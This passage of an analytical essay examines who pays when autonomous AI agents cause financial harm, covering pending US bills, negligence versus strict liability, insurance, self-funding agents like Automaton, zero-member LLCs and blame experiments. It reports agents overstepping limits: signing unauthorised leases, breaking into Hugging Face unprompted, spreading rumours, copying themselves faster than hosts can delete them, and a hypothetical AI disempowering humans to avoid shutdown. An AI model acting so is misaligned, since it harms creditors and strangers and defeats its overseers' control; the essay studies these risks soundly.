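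The shop's owner could claim her $450,000 from the deployer if it also built the agent, because it would then count as a developer. The deployer's terms limit her to $1,200, but the bill makes unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. If she had ordered the leases herself, she would have no claim, because an agent is not defective just because it signs what its user tells it to sign.

The bill could also make her liable. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others, so it covers the shop's owner as well as the company that sold her the subscription. A deployer is directly liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. It can then claim the money back from the developer,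 though it is unlikely to recover much from a bankrupt one. This rule gives large businesses a good reason to avoid developers with no money, but it is harsh on a shopkeeper, who can hardly be expected to audit the company behind her software.

The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so California's ban on blaming the AI would probably survive.

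### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face break-in and rogue agents. The next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a second bill. It deals only with hacking, so it would not benefit the shop's lessors. It would, however, help with the problem of intent in the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking statute.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with separate rules for companies that run AI agents and companies that build them. The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.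 Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

The rule for operators leaves it unclear who has to be reckless. In MeriTalk's wording, it is the agent, but the Ninth Circuit has called an AI assistant a tool, and a tool can't be reckless. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". His description is easier to apply because a court can decide whether the deployment was reckless from what people at the company knew and did.

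The rule for developers is essentially negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime. Murphy says the heads of AI companies could face prison. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that participants at an October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Hawley's op-ed described charging companies that *know* what their agents can do, but the words "or had reason to know" could determine whether a founder is acquitted or sent to prison.

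In the Hugging Face case, the new rule would make prosecution much easier, because prosecutors would not have to prove that OpenAI's staff intended the access. The staff were testing how well the agents could hack, so they could not plausibly deny knowing the agents might be good at it. The dispute would be over whether a closed test environment, with the agents' usual guardrails turned off, was a reasonable safeguard. The bill matters most when nobody ordered the break-in, because existing law would already cover one that OpenAI's staff had ordered.

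Neither bill is likely to pass. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in November 2026 Dickinson Wright wrote that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, though some in his party want it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

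### Negligence or strict liability?

Suppose a precaution, such as a limit on what an agent can sign, costs the developer $20,000 and cuts the chance of a $450,000 loss from 10% to 2%. The average loss falls from $45,000 to $9,000, and because that $36,000 saving is more than the $20,000 cost, the precaution is worth taking.

A developer that can pay damages in full will take the precaution under either rule. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $45,000 without the precaution and $29,000 with it, including the precaution's cost. Under negligence, a court asks whether the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent on average, a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. This one does, so a developer that skips it is careless and again expects to pay $45,000. A developer that takes it spends $20,000 and owes nothing more, and victims bear the remaining $9,000 in expected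 harm.

Whether developers are liable for that $9,000 affects how many agents they release. Suppose each agent earns its developer $6,000 after the cost of the precaution and still causes $9,000 of losses on average. Under negligence, the developer keeps releasing agents, although each does more harm than it earns. Under strict liability, the developer has to charge more or stop releasing them.

The objection that liability stifles innovation is more serious if the developer's $6,000 is not the whole benefit. If each agent also brings $10,000 of benefits to people who don't pay for it, perhaps by making local shops cheaper, then society gains a net $7,000 from each release, and strict liability might prevent those releases. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan discusses such "externalized benefits" in relation to strict liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most agents.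 Nobody knows how large these benefits are for agents that run businesses, though the agents that Andon Labs put in charge of shops have produced few so far.

Politicians usually make the objection in terms of China. Senator Joni Ernst said at the September hearing that the United States must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares holding AI companies liable for hacking to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in its car. The comparison works for directed harm, where a criminal uses the system, but not for the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody told the agents to go there. That case is closer to a car driving itself into a bank, for which the manufacturer would expect a claim.

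The best argument for strict liability is that a court can judge only the precautions that the claimant's lawyers know about and can explain. The most useful precaution might be a change to how the developer rewards a model during training, and an outsider may never learn that it was possible. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every loss it fails to prevent, so it has a reason to look for that change.

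Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told the September hearing that agents often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Companies rely on other AI systems for this supervision. If no one can do better, that is probably reasonable care, and the victims of any harm it fails to prevent get no compensation. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

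Calling negligence inadequate is perhaps too strong, since reasonable care doesn't eliminate the risk of driving either, and negligence still governs most road accidents. But drivers impose similar risks on one another, whereas Hugging Face was not running agents against OpenAI.

*Just Strict Liability* argues from fairness. It holds that people owe one another a kind of attention that machines can't give, so someone who hands a job to a machine fails the people affected, even if doing so was reasonable, and should compensate them. The argument is persuasive when the person harmed is a patient or a pedestrian. It is weaker when the harmed party is a company that leases out servers, because the company expected rent rather than attention and may well have used a program to approve the leases.

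Several scholars would use both rules. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and types of harm call for different rules, some of which legislatures would have to create. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme for some AI harms, modelled on workers' compensation, that would pay fixed benefits without proof of fault. For financial AI, he would keep the existing duties of care and loyalty for bad advice but impose strict liability for failures of execution. A robot adviser fails in execution if it buys ten times as many shares as its client ordered, but not if it sensibly recommends a share that later falls.

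Logue's distinction would suit business agents. If a deployer promises that its agent will stay within a $10,000 limit, a court can easily check whether it did, and it would be fair to hold the deployer liable for every breach without proof of carelessness. A court would find it much harder to judge whether an advertising campaign was wise. A user who wants an agent to take commercial risks should bear the ordinary losses from those risks.

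### Developers who can't pay

All of this assumes that the developer can pay the award. If it has only $100,000, it can lose no more than that, however large the award. The precaution then costs $20,000 but cuts the developer's own average loss by only $8,000, from $10,000 to $2,000. A developer that considers only the money will not take it, although everyone else would be much better off if it did.

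The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Switching to negligence doesn't solve it:

| Developer | Rule | Average cost without the precaution | Average cost with the precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | Strict liability | $45,000 | $29,000 | Yes |
| Can pay in full | Negligence | $45,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Has $100,000 | Strict liability | $10,000 | $22,000 | No |
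| Has $100,000 | Negligence | $10,000 | $20,000 | No |

Strict liability requires a slightly richer developer than negligence does to induce this precaution. Under strict liability, a developer takes it only if it has more than $250,000. Under negligence, $200,000 is enough, because a careful developer owes nothing. A developer with $220,000 would therefore take the precaution only under negligence.

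The problem could affect agents more than most products, because a start-up with few assets can build an agent on another company's model and sell it to thousands of customers. A rich developer might also put its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with almost no money. Courts normally respect the separation between a parent company and its subsidiary, so stricter liability could encourage this arrangement without making anyone more careful.

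The AI LEAD Act would make deployers liable in place of an insolvent developer. The EU directive makes the importer liable alongside a manufacturer based outside the Union, and lets member states compensate victims of insolvent companies from a special scheme, preferably without using public money. Such a scheme compensates the victims but does not make the insolvent company more careful. One argument for the criminal penalties in the AI Agent Accountability Act is that prison is a threat even to people with no money. But prison is a poor remedy for unpaid rent, and it would be unjust to imprison people who did nothing blameworthy just because they couldn't pay.

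### What compulsory insurance would change

Most countries require drivers to have insurance so that a victim can collect even if the driver is poor. A similar rule would make developers take the missing $350,000 into account. An insurer that had to cover the whole $450,000 would need to charge $45,000 for an agent without the precaution and $9,000 for one with it, plus its own expenses. The developer with $100,000 would then take the precaution, because spending $20,000 on it would save $36,000 on the premium.

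This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has done so. If it can't, it has to charge developers the same whether they have or not, and the incentive disappears. An insurer can easily check for a limit on what an agent may sign. It would have more trouble checking how a developer trained its model, and would probably have to ask for tests or for access to the agent's logs. The minimum cover also matters, because if the law required only $100,000, the insurance would add little incentive.

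Compulsory insurance would create another difference between directed and self-directed expansion, because liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose. The insurer would pay if an agent took over a stranger's computers on its own, but could refuse if the developer had ordered the takeover. If the developer couldn't pay the damages either, the victim would be worse off than if the agent had acted on its own. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim and then reclaim the money from the developer, as some countries do for motor insurance.

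Neither the directive nor the two bills require insurance, though the Commission must report on its availability by December 2030. At the October panel that Keith reported on, one proposal drew on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American law that requires operators of nuclear reactors to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator contributes to the difference, up to a fixed limit. Developers in such a pool would have a reason to watch one another's safety, since they would share the cost of an accident. But the Act is designed for rare disasters, and motor insurance is the better model for a loss of $450,000.

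One objection is that, even with the precaution, the insurance in this example adds more than $9,000 to the price of each agent, which large companies can absorb more easily than new ones. But without insurance, the agent's victims pay the same $9,000. If a developer can't afford the premium or pass it on to its customers, its product survives only because other people bear its losses. That may still be justified if the product has large benefits for outsiders, but a subsidy would be a more honest way to pay for those benefits than leaving lessors and universities with the bills.

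Insurers may also be unable to set a price. The panel pointed out that past losses are a poor guide because the technology is changing fast, and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. The 10% and 2% in the example are invented, and nobody has real figures to replace them.

Shared weaknesses could be the more serious obstacle. An insurer covering 1,000 shops, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $450,000 loss, would expect to pay about $9 million a year. If the shops' agents fail independently, about 20 will fail in a typical year and almost never more than 35, so the insurer can manage with about $16 million. But if all the shops use the same model, and a faulty update would make every agent overspend at once, there might instead be a 2% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together. The average payout would still be $9 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer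 would owe $450 million. It would have to hold far more capital, limit how many customers it accepts per model, or exclude failures that start with the model. With that exclusion, the policies would not pay when most victims needed them.

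## Self-funding agents and the proposal to hold the system itself liable

Insurance and lawsuits both depend on there being someone to buy the policy or be sued. Some programmers are trying to build agents that would need no human sponsor. These agents would earn money, pay for their own computing and keep running after their makers lost interest. If such an agent ran up debts, its creditors might have no human to sue, and current law would not let them sue the agent instead. Some scholars therefore propose giving AI systems their own legal status and assets.

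### What Automaton does

One attempt to build such an agent is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software that anyone can download. TBPN Digest (2026) describes it in February 2026 as an experiment by Sigil Wen, who thinks AI systems lack autonomy mainly because they cannot pay for things without a human's permission. According to Conway Research, it works like this:

1. The program creates a cryptocurrency wallet for the agent. It asks the person launching it for a name, a first instruction and the address of that person's own wallet.
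2. The agent runs in a loop. It reviews its balance and recent history, chooses an action, carries it out and looks at the result.
3. It pays for servers and AI models with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.
4. As its balance falls, it switches to cheaper models and drops inessential tasks. At zero it stops.
5. If it does well, it can rent another server, put money into a second agent's wallet, write that agent's first instruction and leave it to run.

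The agent can rewrite most of its own code, but not a short "constitution" that forbids it to harm or defraud anyone, even to stay in operation.

Conway Research calls this the first AI that can "earn its own existence". The code shows that somebody has put the parts together, but not that any copy has earned more than it spent, and the company's description gives no earnings. The person who launched an agent can also add money to its wallet with a one-line command, so a copy that has run for months may have been running on that person's money.

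The agents are also less independent than the slogan makes them sound, because they run on Conway Cloud, the project's own server business, which could switch them off. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reported soon after the launch that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could provide its services at scale.

Bankless also reports an objection from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, the network that holds the agents' wallets. He thinks such agents wrongly lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. The software developer Nader Dabit replied that cryptocurrency has usually advanced when somebody released something odd before anyone saw the point of it. Dabit may be right, but a longer feedback loop also means that people discover an agent's debts later. A shop owner who checks her account every week will find unexpected leases within a week, but somebody who launched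 an agent and stopped checking on it may not learn of them until a lawyer gets in touch.

### The remaining technical barriers

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what a system would need before its makers could walk away and leave it running. They describe four levels. At the first, a human pays the bills and can end everything by closing an account. An agent reaches the second when its expected income covers its costs:

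expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Andon Market, the shop that the agent Luna runs, would fail this test, because its bill for Anthropic's model alone was about as large as its income, and it also had to pay for rent, wages and stock.

An agent that passes the test can still lose its server. An agent at the third level copies itself to new servers faster than anyone shuts the copies down, for example by starting four copies a day when hosts delete three. Agents at the fourth level also change their own methods as websites block them and profitable work becomes scarce. Automaton has features meant for both levels, but because it depends on one host, it reaches the second level at best, and only if some copy breaks even.

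Qu and colleagues see several remaining barriers. Small mistakes accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may break something that used to work. Researchers also lack good tests that count an agent's costs as well as its income. On a 2025 test of complete freelance projects, the best agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time, though agents have improved much since then.

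Better models may not remove every barrier to self-funding. Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that self-funding agents would compete with one another, which would lower the price of what they sell and raise the price of the computing they buy. An agent could become far more capable and still not cover its costs if its rivals improved just as fast.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time. They cite one developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent that is losing money can also harm its creditors, since it is more likely to leave debts.

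### Who would owe the $450,000?

Suppose a man puts $1,000 into an AI agent's wallet and tells the agent to earn enough to keep running. It starts an online business and, without anyone telling it to, leases servers from ten companies that bill in arrears. A year later it owes them $450,000 and has $50,000 left.

The code's author is easy to find but hard to hold liable. Automaton's licence disclaims all liability. The lessors never accepted the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't bind them, but they would have to prove that publishing the code was careless and overcome the courts' usual reluctance to compensate pure economic loss. An author who set no limit on debts would be easier to blame than one whose limit the launcher removed.

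The person who launched the agent is the more natural defendant. American law treats a program as the tool of whoever uses it, and nobody else took over this one. He might argue that he stopped using it months ago, but someone who starts a machine is usually still responsible for what it does unattended, and the agent was still following his instruction.

His better argument is that the agent had no authority to take out the leases. The lessors never knew he existed, so they cannot say that he led them to believe the agent had his permission. If a court applied the rules for human agents, he would generally owe the rent only if he had actually authorised the leases. An instruction to earn money, with no limit, might cover some leases, but it is harder to read as permission to commit 450 times what he put in. If he had ordered the leases, he would owe the full amount, and if he had known that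 the agent could not pay, he might also be guilty of fraud. The lack of an order matters more here than it did for the shop's owner, whose business account gave the lessors something to rely on.

A company that rents out servers is not normally liable for its customers' debts, and in this example the hosts are the victims. Still, a host may be the only one who can reach the money. The wallet's secret key will often be stored in a file on a rented machine, and a court could order the host to stop the agent and hand over the key. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes running agents on secure hardware that would keep such keys hidden so that outsiders could trust the agent's work, but this could also prevent the agent's creditors from reaching its money.

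A court has another option, because the companies that issue the main stablecoins can usually freeze the tokens at a particular address.

The lessors should also look at where the profits went. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps everything it earns, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy has its own wallet but passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first, since developers have more reason to build them.

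If the agent had sent the launcher $40,000 while running out of money, the lessors would want that money back. The law often lets creditors recover what an insolvent debtor gave away, but the debtor must be a legal person, which the agent is not. The lessors would do better to argue that the business was always the launcher's, because he would find it hard to disown the leases while keeping the profits they produced.

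In some cases nobody will pay. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that covers its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner has died. By then the heirs may have spent the estate. The launcher may instead live in a country whose courts will not help, or the lessors may never learn his name. The lessors would then bear any loss they could not recover from the agent's wallet.

### Software that its makers can no longer change

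Payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so the lessors could trace the first deposit into the agent's wallet back to the launcher's wallet. To prevent this, the launcher could send the money through Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum network that pools many people's coins and lets each person withdraw the same amount to a new address. In 2020 its developers held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed everyone's ability to alter or delete the programs that run the pools.

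North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen cryptocurrency, and in 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it. Six users sued. The Treasury's main power was to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court held that property must be capable of being owned. Nobody could change these programs, remove them or stop other people from using them, so nobody owned them and the Treasury could not block them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties.

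The decision interprets sanctions law and does not determine who pays for harm. An agent's creditors would also be in a better position than the Treasury. The coins in a wallet are property by Willett's test, because whoever has the key can keep everyone else from spending them. A running agent needs a server, and the server's owner can turn it off, while computers all over the world keep copies of Tornado Cash.

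The decision also did not clear the developers, who could be identified even though the programs had no owner. American prosecutors had already charged two of them, and the Dutch authorities had arrested a third. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

The ruling gives developers an incentive to give up control of their programs. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the power to change their programs may leave those programs open to sanctions, even though one statute on blockchain-based organisations requires them to keep it. The EU's product liability directive creates a similar incentive, because a manufacturer that gives up the power to update its software may regain its defence against liability for defects that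 arise after the sale. Lawmakers could remove the incentive by holding makers responsible for the decision to give up control if that decision was careless.

### A company without members

Tornado Cash's programs were not legal persons. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks American law already offers a way to give a program nearly the same powers as one. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of business whose owners, or members, do not owe its debts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

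1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

A company with no members remains. It can own property and sign leases, and its creditors can sue it.

Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute allows some LLCs to survive the loss of their last member, and that a definition should not override a specific rule.

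He also describes ways around the objection. A founder could form two companies, make each a member of the other and then leave both. Or the founder could appoint 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the program would stay in charge. A founder needs only one state to allow the arrangement, because the others generally accept that state's rules on how a company formed there is run internally.

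Bayern makes a good case that somebody could do this, especially since operating agreements are private and no official routinely reads them. He leaves open whether states should allow it.

The company would give the lessors a defendant, and they would win by default if the program failed to hire a lawyer. But they would collect only the $50,000. Without the company, they could at least have argued that the launcher owed the whole $450,000. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of a company they deliberately underfunded, but a founder who has left is no longer an owner. He would still be liable for his own fraud or carelessness.

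### Foxes, wolves and strays

The Harvard scheme that likens dangerous, ownerless AI systems to wolves also covers milder cases. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock describes an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. He calls it a fox because it had no owner but did little damage. A wolf might be an agent that can empty people's cryptocurrency wallets and answers to nobody. He uses stray dogs as the comparison for agents that somebody started and then forgot about.

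Access to money makes an agent much more dangerous in this scheme. The man's agent might therefore count as a stray or a fox while it has $1,000 and as a wolf once it signs leases, although no human has done anything in between. A regulator that classified agents only at launch would miss the change.

Weinstock wants agents to carry digital collars that identify an owner. A bank's website could turn away any agent without one, and an online shop could let it browse but not buy. A lessor could likewise demand payment in advance. This precaution takes little effort and works even if the police never find whoever launched the agent.

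Harvard Magazine reports that Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds for harm caused by agents that nobody can trace. Such a fund would be a good way to compensate a university whose computers an agent had taken over. There is less reason for it to pay lessors who gave credit to an agent without a collar, because that would reward them for not checking.

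Modern animal law has a rule that may be more useful than the medieval ones. Under England's Animals Act 1971, if an animal no longer has an owner or anyone in possession of it, its last keeper remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. A similar rule for AI agents would stop whoever launched one from escaping responsibility by walking away. It would not help if that person is dead, penniless or impossible to identify.

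### The case for suing the agent

Leibo and colleagues propose treating those cases the way maritime law treats ships. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts therefore let claimants sue the ship itself, and if nobody appears to defend it, the court can sell it to pay them. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

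An agent with this limited status would not have the right to vote, but it would still need what Leibo and colleagues call an address. This is a stable way to identify and reach the agent, such as an entry in a public register or a cryptographic key.

The comparison with ships works better for the funds than for the software. A ship is unique and can be sold, whereas a copy of a free program is worth almost nothing and another copy may be running elsewhere. If the wallet is empty, arresting the software may prevent further debts but will not pay the existing ones.

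Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI systems rights. As Pearson summarises their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they worry about a future system with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them. It would expect humans to shut it down if they caught it acting unlawfully, so its best strategy might be to disempower them first. If the system could own property, it would have a lawful way to pursue its goals and something to lose.

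Pearson doubts that property would restrain a system that was already hostile, since it could hide its money or pay people to act for it. The systems that cared most about money might also accumulate the most. Both sides describe machines more independent than Automaton, whose launcher gave it its first instruction. An agent's right to own property helps the lessors only if the agent owns enough to pay them.

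Salib and Goldstein, with Yonathan Arbel, have also proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation". An authority would issue a digital certificate tied to a secret key, and anything that signed with the key would act for the corporation. Courts would not have to decide whether a thousand copies of a program were one agent or a thousand. Pearson points out that the proposal assumes a human owner on record, so it does not cover an agent that has none.

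Another difficulty is that the entity making the decisions may not be the one that pays, which Pearson calls the "incidence problem". An agent could sign leases under one certificate, move its earnings to a wallet under another and then abandon the first. A company's managers can try the same thing, but a court can question and imprison them.

### Eleven cents on the dollar

Legal personality would not put any more money in the wallet. With $450,000 of debts and $50,000 of assets, the lessors would recover:

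$50,000 ÷ $450,000 = 0.111

That is about 11 cents per dollar owed. If each of the ten lessors is owed $45,000, each receives $5,000 and loses $40,000. The vending-machine agent that held a "Happy Hour" could have covered about 0.2 cents per dollar of the orders it accepted.

Even the 11 cents depends on somebody stopping the agent in time. Automaton stops by itself only when its balance reaches zero, and by then the creditors have nothing left to seize. If the man's agent spends $500 a day on models and servers and earns nothing, the lessors lose another $500 every day. In English law, the directors of a hopelessly insolvent company have to consider its creditors, and a court can make them pay personally if they keep trading regardless. A company run by a program may have no director to whom these rules apply.

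| Situation | Lessors recover | Per dollar owed |
|---|---|---|
| A court seizes the wallet at once | $50,000 | 11 cents |
| A court seizes it 40 days later | $30,000 | 7 cents |
| A court seizes it at once and recovers $40,000 from the launcher | $90,000 | 20 cents |
| The launcher is liable and can pay | $450,000 | 100 cents |
| An insurer covers the debts | $450,000 | 100 cents |

A legislature could require an agent to post collateral with a third party, so that the agent could not spend it. If the collateral had to equal 20% of everything the agent owed, an agent with $50,000 to post could owe no more than $250,000, and its creditors would get back at least 20 cents per dollar. To guarantee full repayment, the agent would have to post a dollar for each dollar it owed, and an agent with that much cash would have little need for credit.

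The rule would also need a central register of what every agent owes, because each of the ten lessors sees only its own lease. Pearson identifies another problem, that an agent with no human backer has to earn its collateral before the law allows it to do business.

Xu suggests that agents with no assets could stake their reputation instead, in the form of a public score based on past work. The threat of a lower score might make an agent more careful, but lowering the score would not cover a lessor's costs, such as electricity. An agent might also start again under a new name.

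Another of Xu's ideas would protect the lessors better. An agent would deposit its payment with a program on a blockchain, which would release the money once the seller had delivered. An agent that paid its lessors this way could not run up $450,000 of unpaid rent. The arrangement would not protect strangers, such as a university whose computers an agent takes over, because they never agreed to any sale.

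Insurance would cost far less than full collateral. In the earlier example, the premium for a developer that took precautions was $9,000 plus expenses, which an agent with $50,000 could afford. But insurers set the price based on a customer's record, and an agent that can change its identity can escape its record. A sensible insurer would probably ask for a human guarantor, whom the lessors could then sue.

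### The agent as a shield

Creditors face a greater risk from a person who uses the agent to avoid liability. Suppose a venture is equally likely to make or lose $450,000, so its average profit is zero. Someone who runs it in his own name and can pay his debts has no financial reason to try it.

Now suppose he puts $50,000 into an agent that is legally a separate person and passes its surplus to him. If the venture succeeds, he receives $450,000. If it fails, he loses only the $50,000 and the creditors lose $400,000. On average, he gains $200,000 and the creditors lose $200,000.

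The owner of an ordinary limited company can make the same bet, and the law allows this because limited liability encourages investment. But banks often make the owner of a small company guarantee its loans, and courts can ban dishonest directors from running companies. Someone who leaves an agent in charge may face neither check.

This status would also give people a reason to lie about who chose what. If the man owes nothing for leases that the agent chose but $450,000 for leases that he ordered, he will be tempted to give the order without leaving a record. He could also set a goal so ambitious that the agent could reach it only by borrowing. The agent might pay a poor person to open accounts for it. Pearson notes that this person might then face all the claims with no money to pay them.

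Qu and colleagues recognise that full personhood could shield people from liability. They would let courts freeze and seize an agent's funds, but would also hold liable the people who "materially enable or benefit from" it, especially if they left out required safeguards. "Benefit" rightly covers the man who collects the surplus, but "enable" is too broad unless a legislature narrows it, because it also covers the lessors.

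Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and would make their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause. Such laws stop a launcher from claiming that the agent is a separate person who owes the debts, but they don't provide anyone to sue when the launcher has disappeared. A ban on personhood alone may also miss Bayern's device, because the legal person there is the company, not the program. The Ohio bill comes closer to stopping it because it would bar AI systems from managing companies.

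Argentina seemed to be moving the other way in June 2026, when President Javier Milei announced a bill for "non-human corporations". The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an AI agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied, as Pearson quotes him, that bankruptcy or the loss of its assets could deter an agent that valued its own survival. That might be true of some future agent, but the lessors would still recover no more than 11 cents on the dollar.

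The bill is more cautious than the announcement. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that a human administrator would have to oversee each company, and that the company would be liable for damage its AI causes. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill also requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. If that liability covers ordinary debts, the lessors could take the company's $50,000 and pursue the promoter for the other $400,000, even if he had not ordered the leases.

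## Experiments on whom people blame

Argentina's bill would name in advance one person who must pay, but few legal systems do this. In American negligence lawsuits, a jury often decides who was at fault. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test how ordinary people make that decision when an AI system has acted with some independence.

### The man who asked for money

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of people in Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants read that a popular AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. They then rated the AI and its user, Henry Brown, from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much each had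 caused the loss and how much each was to blame. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

1. Low AI agency: Brown tells the AI to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at the bank.
2. Medium AI agency: Brown tells it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank.
3. High AI agency: Brown mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence over society, and hacks the bank to get some.

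| AI agency | User: cause | User: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Medium | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| High | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |

Blame depended heavily on whether Brown ordered the hack but very little on whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well, a distinction that Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons relies on. In the third version, Brown had done little more than talk about his plans, but people still rated his blame at 49 out of 100 on average. Their ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 points.

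The third study swapped the roles. When an AI told a man to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank, participants' blame for him averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. But in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, and their participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. It is unclear whether people generally blame machines less or did so only in the bank story.

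The bank story is also an imperfect guide to the shop, because hacking a bank is a crime, while the shop agent only signed too many ordinary leases. People might see that as a business mistake and blame the owner more, or the agent less. Carro and Lagnado also did not ask who should keep any money the AI made.

### Adding a developer

In the fourth study, about 160 more people read the low-agency or medium-agency version with a developer added. In the medium version, the developer had not done enough security testing, and experts thought proper tests could have predicted the failure. Brown's average rating for cause was 38, down from 51 in the second study, and his rating for blame was 36, down from 50. The developer's average was 82 for both. The AI's ratings were 73 for cause and 68 for blame, five or six points lower than before, which could easily be chance.

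Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the story draws blame away from the human already in it, but not from the AI. The evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion implies. They compared two separate groups, the fall in Brown's ratings was barely statistically significant, and the analysis did not show that his ratings fell by more than the AI's. They also changed Brown's part so that he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it closely. That should have made him look worse, so the developer's effect on his ratings may be larger than the measured drop.

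When Brown had ordered the hack, participants blamed him about as much (around 88) whether or not the story included a developer. They gave the developer a blame score of 78 for releasing the AI after testing showed that it could plan attacks on banks. Participants thought this developer was better able to foresee the harm than the one that had skimped on testing (81 against 62), but they blamed the two about equally. If jurors reason in the same way, a developer gains little by avoiding tests that might reveal problems. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Brown was a criminal in one story and not in the other.

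The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The blame assigned to Brown in the medium version fell from 50 to 28.

People may have a good reason for the first of these reductions. A user can fairly assume that a developer has tested its product, so learning that it hadn't makes his trust in it more excusable. The second is much harder to justify, because Brown typed the same words to the same software, and a description of its parts has no bearing on how careful he was. A defence lawyer could still use the effect by describing the system to the jury in detail.

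Carro and Lagnado also think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still blamed humans even when the AI had chosen the crime. But Matthias and Sparrow were writing about who deserves blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Both developers in the study had also behaved badly. A fairer test would check whether people still blame a developer that tested thoroughly and a user who kept watch.

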